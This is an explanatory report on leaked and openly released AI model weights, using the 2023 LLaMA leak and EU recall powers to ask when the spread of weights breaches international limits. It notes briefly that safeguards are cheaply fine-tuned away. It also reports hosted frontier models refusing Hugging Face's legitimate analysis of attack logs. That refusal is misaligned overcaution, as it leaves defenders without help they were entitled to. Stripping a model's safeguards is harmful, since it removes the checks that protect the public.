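# Leaked and openly released AI model weights as a breach of international AI limits

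## Model weights and the limits their spread could breach

An AI model's weights are the numbers needed to run it. A developer produces them by training the model, which takes thousands of specialised chips and months of work for the strongest models, and then stores them in ordinary computer files. Anyone with a copy of the files can run the model or make more copies, and no government has a way to get the copies back.

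Researchers have proposed a kind of agreement in which states would jointly limit advanced AI, roughly as past treaties limited nuclear weapons. Suppose a company in one member state publishes the weights of a powerful model, or a thief steals them. The model may then turn up in places where the members had agreed it should not be. Whether the state of origin (the state from whose jurisdiction the weights came) breached the agreement depends partly on law and partly on how suspicious its rivals are, but it depends first on exactly what got out and what the agreement limited.

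### What weights are

A language model's software splits the user's text into short pieces called tokens, turns each into a list of numbers, and passes those numbers through many layers, multiplying them by the weights in each layer. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Whatever the model learns is stored in the weights, which are random before training, so the model at first produces gibberish. During training, the developer's computers have the model predict the next token in a vast body of text, measure the error, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

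In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) distinguish a model's weights from its training data and code. Programmers write source code, and other programmers can read it. The code that runs a language model is fairly short, and for many models it is public. The weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and reading through them reveals almost nothing. Özcan and colleagues call a model "open-weight" rather than "open-source" when its developer publishes only the weights, because outsiders cannot rebuild it from scratch without the data and training code. Those missing parts matter to scientists who want to reproduce the work, but people don't need them to use the model or strip out its safeguards.

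Most people who use AI have hosted access, meaning they reach the model through a website or a programming interface (API) while the weights stay on the provider's computers. The provider can refuse a request, keep a log, close an account or withdraw the model, but it has none of these controls over a person who runs a private copy.

Some rough figures show how lopsided the costs are. Take a model with 70 billion weights. At two bytes each they fill 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The usual measure of a training run is its total of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a common rule of thumb puts that total at six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. With 15 trillion tokens:

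6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Running the finished model takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The training run took about 45 billion times as much. Anyone who copies the file gets the product of the whole run and needs only the compute to generate answers. A frontier-class model, one close in ability to the strongest available at the time, may be many times larger and need a rack of expensive machines, but the ratio of training compute to running compute is similar.

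Altering a model also takes little compute. Post-training is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour or abilities. Its best-known form is fine-tuning, which trains the model a little more on a chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or one part in 150,000 of the original run. Özcan and colleagues warn that people can fine-tune away a model's safeguards at minimal cost and effort, and that even well-meaning users sometimes weaken them without noticing. Licence terms do not reliably control how people use a model. Meta's licence prohibited military uses, but people allegedly used its open-weight models for Chinese military purposes.

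### How weights spread

An open release is a developer's deliberate publication of weights for anyone to download. It happens in public, so its date and the developer's intent are clear. Developers usually publish the weights through a site such as Hugging Face, the central repository for open models, which hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025.

A developer can also share the weights with selected recipients, such as academic researchers or a business customer, on condition that they do not pass them on. One careless recipient is then enough for the weights to leak. Weights can also be stolen by an outsider who breaks into the developer's network or an employee who takes the files. The theft may stay hidden for a long time because the developer still has its own copy. A foreign intelligence service that stole weights would also have strong reasons to keep quiet about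 it.

However model weights first get out, anyone who holds them can pass copies to others. The licence generally allows this after an open release, but not after a restricted one. Meta's LLaMA model spread across the internet through such unauthorised copying in 2023, after the company had offered it to approved researchers.

The word "leak" covers any spread of weights without the developer's permission, whether through theft, an insider or a recipient who passes them on. A single stolen copy in a rival's laboratory counts as a leak, but authorised downloads do not, however many there are.

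Distillation, which is easy to confuse with the leak or release of weights, means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one so that the new model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities. This can be done through hosted access, without the stronger model's weights ever leaving the provider's computers. A rule about the movement of weights would therefore not cover distillation unless the drafters specifically included it.

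### Four kinds of limit

An agreement could limit the size of training runs, what models can do, how developers deploy them, or who developers may transfer them to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mainly at the American research institute RAND, gives examples that fit the first three: a ceiling on training operations, a maximum score on a test of dangerous abilities, and a requirement to evaluate powerful models before wide deployment. A leak affects each kind of limit differently.

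**Training size.** A training limit forbids training runs above a stated number of FLOP. (A later section examines a draft treaty that proposes actual numbers.) Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. The model in the example above used about 6.3 × 10²⁴, so its developer trained it lawfully and breaks no training limit by posting the weights online. A laboratory that secretly runs to 3 × 10²⁵ breaches the limit as soon as the run passes 10²⁵. If the weights later leak, the leak may help expose that breach but does not add a second one. The limit is harder to apply if a stranger downloads the lawful model and trains it for another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither run exceeds the limit, but the resulting model has used about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in total. The drafters would have to decide whether to count the first developer's training toward the second developer's total.

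A limit on models' abilities could be breached after a model's weights are released. Suppose the parties agree that no model may score above a set mark on a test of how much it helps a user design a pathogen. A developer trains its model to refuse such requests, the model scores low, and the developer releases the weights. A month later someone fine-tunes the refusals away, and the altered copy scores above the mark. The state of origin could fairly point out that nobody had breached the limit on the day of release, and its rivals could fairly reply that everyone knew what would happen. Testers could avoid this dispute by trying to strip the safeguards before scoring the model. The original would then probably have failed the test before its release.

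A limit on deployment might let a developer offer a powerful model widely only after evaluators have judged the risks manageable. Publishing untested weights plainly counts as deployment and breaks this rule. Whether a leak breaks it depends on the wording. A state whose company had an untested model stolen has not broken a promise not to deploy such models, but it has broken a promise to ensure that none comes into wide use. Evaluators may also have approved a model only on condition that the provider screen requests and watch for abuse. The provider can meet those conditions when it hosts the model, but a leaked copy runs without them.

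**Transfer.** A transfer limit forbids passing weights to other states, to unapproved companies or to the public. Only this limit directly concerns the spread of weights, and spreading a model's weights can breach it even if the developer trained the model lawfully, tested it and kept it within every ability cap. An open release would breach it immediately. If an engineer sells the files abroad, whether the sale is a breach again depends on the wording. A ban on transfers by the state may not cover the sale, but a duty to keep weights secure probably would.

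Transfer limits would also be harder to check. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, including security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that record a data centre's power use. All six are meant for overseeing large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. Copying a 140-gigabyte file takes one computer and perhaps an afternoon. Only the three layers that rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence) seem to have much chance of detecting it, and Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear even for large-scale activity.

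### What exists in December 2026

No binding international limit of any of these kinds exists. The nearest thing in the United States is a set of promises by companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page text calls for internal controls on a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. None of these measures restricts the publication of weights or sets a standard for guarding them. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

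The companies have since agreed to a deadline of 31 December for forming the internal teams, hiring auditors and announcing a timetable for technical controls, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards in place. Stan (2026) pointed out on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the pledges remain voluntary. There is no deadline for the auditors' work.

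The presidents of the United States and China met in Washington in September 2026 but reached no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. They did agree to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, so it is not yet clear whether a leak of weights would qualify. The two governments were still developing the channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and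 China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination so that AI always remains under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). A day later, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work, and none of these statements mentions weights.

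Wider forums have produced no more, and Özcan and colleagues found in mid-2025 that states had no consensus on open-weight models. Sixty-four signatories supported the declaration from the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The declaration endorsed open-source AI for the public and did not address the particular problems of the most advanced models, so if anything, it favoured openness.

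No binding limit exists, so no government has had to decide whether a leak broke one. The cases in the following sections are therefore evidence only by analogy. They show what states did when weights, or other dangerous things that are easy to copy, spread under different rules or none. A state that had signed a binding limit might act differently.

### Involuntary defection

The American political scientist Robert Putnam's distinction between voluntary and involuntary defection helps explain why leaks are a diplomatic problem as well as a security one. His 1988 article, *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, described international negotiation as a game on two levels: governments bargain with each other, and each must then get its own country to accept the result. A government defects voluntarily if it breaks an agreement because it gains by cheating, and involuntarily if it meant to keep its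 promise but cannot deliver at home. Putnam mostly had failed ratification in mind, such as a legislature voting down a treaty. A leak differs in that an employee or a hacker takes the place of the legislature, but the government has still promised something that other people were able to undo. Putnam thought that the fear of involuntary defection could damage cooperation as much as the fear of cheating, and that outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart because a government that cheats has good reason to plead helplessness. That plea would be easy to make with weights, since a state that wanted an ally to have a forbidden model could deliberately let the files leak and blame a thief, just as a state that had really lost them would. Baker and colleagues argue that governments may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do likewise, since one-sided restraint could leave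 them at a strategic disadvantage. Whether the leak was deliberate or not, a rival with that worry has to contend with the model's new holders and decide whether to trust the state of origin's next promise.

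## The LLaMA leak of 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta, Facebook's owner, announced a family of language models called LLaMA. A week later the models had leaked, and anyone could download them. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. There is detailed public evidence of how fast the models spread, what Meta did to stop the spread, and whom American politicians blamed.

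### From the announcement to the torrent

In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered four models, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, to researchers who lacked the computing power to train their own. The licence allowed only noncommercial use. Meta invited academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories around the world to apply for access, and said it would decide case by case. It said these restrictions were partly to prevent misuse.

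Meta gave approved applicants the model files rather than access to a hosted model. On *LLaMA*, the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, Meta told applicants to fill in a Google form and wait for an email with a download link.

On 3 March someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, as a torrent, which lets people download a large file from one another. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that an engineer, Matthew Di Ferrante, had compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched. Someone also submitted a pull request, or proposed edit, to add the torrent to the official instructions on Meta's GitHub page. Anyone can submit a pull request, but only the project's owner can accept it. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023), the request's title suggested that the change would save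 bandwidth. The request was presumably a joke, but it advertised the torrent on Meta's own page.

The leak then sped up because the leaker had mistakenly left their own download link in the torrent's files. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as "shawwn", had started downloading the torrent and did not want to wait more than 16 hours for it to finish. In an interview transcript, Presser (2023) describes finding the link in the partly downloaded files. It still worked, and it fetched the weights straight from Meta at far higher speed. Presser announced the discovery on Twitter, and Meta shut off the link within two hours. About 90 minutes later, Presser had put a full copy on Cloudflare, a hosting service that charged nothing for outgoing traffic, and had changed a public download script to fetch the files from there.

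Presser thought the leaker was an approved recipient and not a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person by checking the link against its own list. Meta refused to discuss the leak's origin with The Verge.

### How long a copy takes

Anyone can work out the download time from the size of the model. At two bytes per weight, the largest LLaMA model fills 130 gigabytes:

65 × 10⁹ weights × 2 bytes = 1.3 × 10¹¹ bytes = 1.04 × 10¹² bits

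A connection of 100 megabits per second carries 10⁸ bits each second:

1.04 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 10,400 seconds, or about 2.9 hours

The real figures were similar. In the notes to the download script *llama-dl*, Presser gives the combined size of the four models as 235,164,838,073 bytes, almost exactly two bytes for each of their roughly 118 billion weights. A server in Chicago downloaded the whole set in 98 minutes. The torrent would have taken about six hours on 4 March.

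An ordinary download comes from one server, and whoever controls that server can delete the file. Torrent software instead splits the file into pieces, and each computer that has received a piece offers it to others that still need it. The link contains a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so a downloader can check that pieces from strangers are genuine. Once a few people are sharing complete copies, others can still download the file after the original poster disconnects. A court can order a website to stop listing the link, but people can still paste it into a chat message because it is only a line of text.

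If everyone who held the 65-billion-weight model passed on one full copy every three hours, a single copy would become two after three hours and 256 after a day. This is only an illustration, because real users have different connection speeds and many stop sharing once they have the file. But a government that wanted every copy back would have had to act within hours and reach private computers in many countries at once.

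### Meta's takedown notices

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness. According to Fortune (2023), the company also said it would not end its open research.

At the same time, Meta asked hosting sites to remove copies. In the first week Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, passed on a notice that Meta had requested the removal of one user's copy as an unauthorised distribution. He also warned other users not to upload the weights. Vice found the user's page offline soon afterwards.

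On 20 March, 17 days after the torrent appeared, a contractor sent GitHub Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which targeted Presser's script. The notice claimed copyright in LLaMA and alleged infringement by the script's page and most of the copies other users had made of it. GitHub applied the notice to the page and all its copies, 403 pages in total. These pages distributed a short script, not the weights, and people could still use the torrent without GitHub. The script's page was later readable on GitHub again. Meta's copyright claim was also open to dispute, because copyright protects human authorship and nobody writes a model's weights by hand.

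The notices mostly affected people who were inclined to obey them. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, pointed out the irony that bad actors would use the leaked weights while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made a similar complaint in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, saying Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. A government using the same legal tools would probably have had the same trouble, because it could have removed the weights from large American websites but not from a foreign laboratory that had already downloaded them.

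### What people built within weeks

The leaked model disappointed people at first. Presser traced the poor output to Meta's default settings for choosing each next word, changed them, and within days of the leak judged the results close to those of GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020. By 5 March another user had reported running the 65-billion-weight version on a single rented AI chip for $1.50 an hour.

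On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Bulgaria, released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. It uses quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, here in four bits instead of sixteen. In *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) describes running the 7-billion-weight model and then the 13-billion-weight model on a laptop by 11 March. Quantisation had shrunk the smaller one to 4 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit connection can download in under six minutes. On 12 March someone ran it on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, at ten seconds per token, and on 13 March someone else ran it on a phone at 26 seconds per token. Both were too slow for practical use, but Willison had expected to wait years before he could run a model of this class at home.

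LLaMA was trained to continue text, not to follow instructions. On 13 March, ten days after the leak, a Stanford team announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The team started with 175 examples of instructions and answers written by people, and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model to generate 52,000 more in the same style for under $500. Fine-tuning on these examples took three hours on eight AI chips and cost less than $100. In a small blind comparison, five team members preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The team warned that Alpaca often stated falsehoods.

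Alpaca combined Meta's weights with distillation from an OpenAI model. OpenAI's terms forbade using its model's outputs to develop competing models, and the Stanford team gave this as one reason for barring commercial use.

The Stanford team appears to have used an authorised copy of LLaMA. It thanked Meta, followed the research licence, and asked the company for guidance before releasing Alpaca's weights. It eventually published only the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's. The tatsu-lab *Stanford Alpaca-7B* page explains that users have to combine these with Meta's original weights. Honest users therefore still needed Meta's approval, but someone with a leaked copy could combine the weights in the same way.

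Presser clearly used leaked files, but it is less clear whether the laptop and phone demonstrations did. Gerganov's llama.cpp did not need a leaked copy, and Justine (2023), a contributor to it, told new users to request access from Meta. But the leaked and official files were identical, so a working demonstration did not show where its owner had got the weights. An inspector enforcing a transfer limit would have the same difficulty, and would need records of who had permission as well as the files themselves.

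Stanford could still shut down Alpaca's public demonstration because it hosted it, and did so on 21 March. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) quotes Stanford as citing "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". The training recipe and data stayed online. Taori and colleagues had already acknowledged that people could get round the demonstration's filter and watermark once they had weights of their own.

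### The senators' letter

The most pointed official criticism came in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023, three months after the leak. It was from Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican. The subcommittee had held a hearing on AI the month before.

In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Hawley (2023), the senators mainly criticized Meta for not foreseeing the spread of the weights, which they called regrettable but predictable. Given the "seemingly minimal protections", they wrote, Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" and must have anticipated abuse. They accused the company of failing to meaningfully assess the risks and complained that the model had few safeguards. LLaMA wrote a note in which someone pretends to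 be a person's son and begs for money, a request that ChatGPT refused.

They granted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they objected that a company can update a centralised model in response to abuse, while a model that becomes public stays available to criminals permanently.

The senators asked Meta nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. They asked how it had assessed, before the release, the chance that the weights would reach unauthorised people, how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, and what safeguards it had against a leak. They also asked what it had done since to track the model's use, including any takedown notices, whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API or a closed environment on its own computers, and whether it had a policy for deciding when a model was too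 capable to publish. The last two questions concerned Meta's use of customers' personal data.

If states had a duty to keep weights secure, another government would ask the state of origin similar questions. The senators judged Meta by the precautions it could have taken and paid little attention to the thief or careless recipient. However, the two senators did not accuse Meta of breaking any law, and their letter did not have the force of a subpoena.

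They also doubted that "leak" was the right word. They put it in quotation marks and added that, although Meta described the event as a leak, its chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. Meta had a motive to let the weights spread, so its account of losing control of them sounded convenient. This kind of suspicion makes involuntary defection hard to prove. Meta did shut off the leaked link within hours and send takedown notices, which would be odd for a company that wanted the files to spread, but a rival government could dismiss both actions as staged.

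### Llama 2 and the Chinese military

Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 in partnership with Microsoft. It offered the weights to individuals and businesses as well as researchers, and allowed many commercial uses. Users still had to accept a licence and request a download, but Meta told them to expect access on Hugging Face within a day or two. The largest version had 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 50% more than the largest leaked model.

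The release of Llama 2 does not prove that Meta had welcomed the leak. The company may have concluded that the damage was small and the benefits large. Legally, the two events would still look very different. The US government could have said in March that an unknown person had acted against Meta's wishes. In July, the government let an American company release weights openly, four and a half months after the leak had publicly shown how weights spread.

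Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, published on 1 November 2024, reported that Chinese researchers had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for potential military use, which Meta's licence bans. In a June paper, six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, had described how they turned the model into "ChatBIT", a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Reuters did not report evidence that Chinese forces had used the tool.

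Published accounts differ on the base model. Ghanaian Times' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a reprint of the Reuters report, names Llama 2 13B, while SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024) calls it Llama 13B. The difference matters for blame. Researchers using Llama 2 would have started from weights that Meta had deliberately made available, whereas those using the first LLaMA may have had either a leaked copy or one that Meta had approved. An outside observer could not tell from the finished tool which of these had happened.

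Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and violated its acceptable-use policy. It also argued that one outdated American model was irrelevant given how much China was already investing in AI. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that anyone could keep China out, saying "No, I don't see how you can" in the Reuters report, as carried by the Pakistani business magazine Profit.

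In the same month, Meta changed its policy to let US government agencies use its models for national-security work. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, discusses this change alongside the Chinese case. Meta had good commercial and patriotic reasons for the change, but a Chinese official could still read the revised terms as an open release that armed the United States while forbidding China the same use, even if the ban did not work.

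### What Washington could have done

The US government had the most control before 24 February. It could have required Meta to give researchers only hosted access, as the senators later suggested, which would have prevented this leak. But officials would have needed legal authority to impose that condition on a model whose dangers were mostly hypothetical, and the first American export controls on weights came later.

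During the following week, the US government could have checked how Meta vetted applicants or threatened to penalize recipients who passed on the files. Either might have deterred the leaker. However, Meta had invited applications from around the world, so the leaker may have been outside the United States. If an approved researcher in another country posted the torrent, the model was trained in the United States but leaked from abroad. A treaty that holds the state of origin responsible would have to define whether that is the country where a model was trained or the country where it was leaked.

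After 3 March there was very little time to contain the leak. Even Meta, which controlled the leaked link and noticed the problem the same night, gained only the 90 minutes that Presser needed to set up another source. Officials could have investigated the leaker and pressed Cloudflare, GitHub and Hugging Face to act sooner. A prosecution might have discouraged the next leaker, and faster removal would have inconvenienced casual users, but neither would have recovered the existing copies.

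Before Meta released Llama 2 in July, the government had a second chance to prevent a model from spreading. A law against open releases would have worked on Meta, a large American company that announced its plans publicly, had assets to lose and employed lawyers. The United States had no such law, and many people, including the two senators in part, saw real value in open models. But if a treaty had banned transfers, the United States could hardly have claimed it was unable to stop the release.

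Neither the training of LLaMA nor the leak would have breached the 10²⁵ FLOP training limit in the earlier example. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which works out to about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly one-eighteenth of the limit.

Parts of the LLaMA case may not apply to a more dangerous model. LLaMA was good for its size. Azhar, Touvron and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-weight version beat the much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks. But GPT-3 was nearly three years old, and OpenAI released the far stronger GPT-4 eleven days after the torrent appeared. Running the leaked models also took technical skill. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a flood of personalised spam and phishing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers quoted by The Verge, replied that people had long forecast widespread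 malicious use of language models and that there seemed to be no documented cases so far. Presser, who did more than most to spread the files, accepted that distributing such models might become dangerous within ten years.

So the mild official reaction is poor evidence of how governments would respond to a leak of a model that could help someone build a weapon. They might search homes, cut off servers and treat the leaker as a spy. Developers would probably also guard such a model more closely, rather than email download links to hundreds of applicants.

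The arithmetic of copying carries over more easily to larger models. A model thirty times the size of the largest LLaMA would fill about 4 terabytes and take three and a half days to download at 100 megabits per second, or under nine hours on a connection ten times faster. Few individuals could afford the machines to run it, but a rival government could, and it would need only one copy.

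## What a government can still control after weights have spread

A government can sometimes control the machine that runs a model, or the company that supplies the machine, even when it can't control the model's weights. Open-weight models have no undo button, as Özcan and colleagues put it, and the LLaMA leak suggests that they are right about the files. But running the weights takes a machine with enough memory, and often the help of a company that rents out such machines.

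The statement that spread is irreversible combines the claim that nobody can recall all the copies with the claim that nobody can limit their use. The first is true, but the second depends on the user. A bank in Frankfurt will probably stop using a model if a regulator tells it to, but a foreign intelligence service won't. Under an international agreement, a state of origin that cannot get the files back might therefore still owe its partners an effort to limit their use.

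### Legal recall

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it. General-purpose models, such as language models, can do many kinds of task, and the provider is normally the developer. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these measures as the most extreme in a sequence that starts with demands for documents and continues with evaluations of the model. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

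The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, a year after providers' obligations began. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

The EU also amended the Act in July 2026, through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It did not change the recall power. The European Commission's *Article 93* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026 and labels amended passages, shows no such labels in that article.

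The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models within the European Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

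A recall would work well against a model available only through hosted access, because the provider can switch it off. In June 2026, after an American export order covering two of its models, Anthropic disabled both for all customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

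If the European Commission requested the recall of an open-weight model that a million people had downloaded, the developer could delete the official files, close its hosted service to Europeans and write to the business customers it knew about. It would have no list of the other people who had copies. It might not even have a legal right to demand that they delete them, since the Apache 2.0 licence, which many developers use for open models, grants its permissions irrevocably.

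The Act defines recalling an AI system as any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Returning a file achieves little, because the sender can keep a copy. The other two measures limit use, and a regulator could impose them on a company that had built the model into a product. However, the definition covers AI systems, while Article 93 covers the models inside them, so a provider could dispute how far the definition applies.

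Most people who alter a downloaded model will escape the duties of a provider of general-purpose models. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested treating a modifier as a new provider if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The fine-tuning run in the first section's example used 1/150,000 of that compute.

The European Commission has more control over a release that has not happened yet. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the enforcement procedure, allows it to order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence points at first sight to an infringement. Such an order could stop a developer that had announced a release date, but it would probably come too late for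 a leak like LLaMA's, which spread within hours.

Article 93 also fits a leak badly because a developer that never offered the model to anyone has nothing to withdraw. Article 55 is more useful because it requires providers of models with systemic risk, roughly the most powerful ones, to protect those models adequately against cyberattacks. A recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) adds that this protection should take accidental leakage into account. The Commission could fine a careless developer under this article. The fine would not affect the leaked copies, but it would give other developers a reason to protect their own models.

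### Hosting sites and cloud providers

European regulators have already found that a foreign developer can ignore them. In 2025 Berlin's data protection authority tried to get DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to withdraw from the German market, but it refused. The regulator then turned to Google and Apple as gatekeepers, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Italy had banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but people could still download the weights from sites such as Hugging Face, as CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) points out.

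CEPS, a Brussels think tank, wants the EU to place legal obligations on GitHub, Hugging Face and similar platforms because the files pass through them. This would have some effect, since the platforms have staff, assets and reputations to protect. The largest models are also awkward to distribute without them, because few volunteers will want to store a file of 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and serve it to strangers.

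The platforms would have trouble deciding what to remove. Gorwa and Veale (2023), who studied moderation on Hugging Face, GitHub and the model-sharing site Civitai, call AI systems one of the trickiest challenges in platform governance, because a system can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool. A platform can recognise an exact copy of a banned model by its digital fingerprint. But a compressed or fine-tuned version has a different fingerprint, and the uploader may not say which model it came from. The Centre for Future Generations notes that Hugging Face already carries thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed. To enforce a ban on modified versions of a model, the platform would have to test uploads itself or trust their labels.

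Governments have more influence over companies that host models than over people who run their own copies. Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce* reports that Chinese models account for 45–46% of the tokens that businesses send through OpenRouter, which routes requests to many different models. Those businesses are using somebody else's machines, even when the weights are free to download. If the United States forbade American companies to host a particular model, much of that use would stop or move abroad. According to the same article, US officials acknowledge that they cannot realistically remove or block models that people have already downloaded and run themselves.

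A cloud provider that rents out bare machines knows who pays the bill and how many chips they use, but it does not normally know which model is running. It could find out by inspecting the memory of the rented machines, but legitimate customers such as hospitals and banks would object. Checking customers' identities and banning certain models in the terms of service would be less intrusive, but would mostly stop people who were careless or wanted to stay within the law.

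Defenders also use these models. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its own systems in 2026, it gave the evidence to hosted frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the request because the logs contained malicious commands. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes how the security team instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If hosting sites had removed GLM-5.2, the team might have lost access to it, even though the attackers could have kept it.

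An international agreement could still require governments to act against sites that host banned weights. Rival governments could check compliance themselves by looking at whether a large public site still offers a banned file. Most other duties concerning weights are harder to check, because a rival government cannot see, for example, whether the state of origin is seriously searching for private copies.

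### Memory and machines

Hobbyists had the smaller LLaMA models running on laptops within days of the leak. The largest open-weight models need far more memory, because a machine has to hold all the weights to run at a reasonable speed. One byte is eight bits, so a model with a trillion weights needs:

10¹² weights × 0.5 bytes = 0.5 TB at 4 bits per weight

10¹² weights × 1 byte = 1 TB at 8 bits per weight

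Storing each weight in 4 bits usually costs some accuracy. The machine also needs extra memory for the text it is working on.

| Number of weights | Memory at 4 bits | Memory at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 70 GB |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 1,000 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 2,800 GB |

The last row is for a model the size of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in July 2026. Kimi K3 was billed as the world's largest open-weight model, according to The Next Web.

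The price of a suitable machine depends on how fast it has to run the model. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 TB of fast memory, just enough for a trillion weights at 8 bits. It cost very roughly $300,000 to $400,000 in 2025. Renting is much cheaper for occasional use. At $3 per chip per hour, a plausible price that year, eight chips cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 for a month of continuous use.

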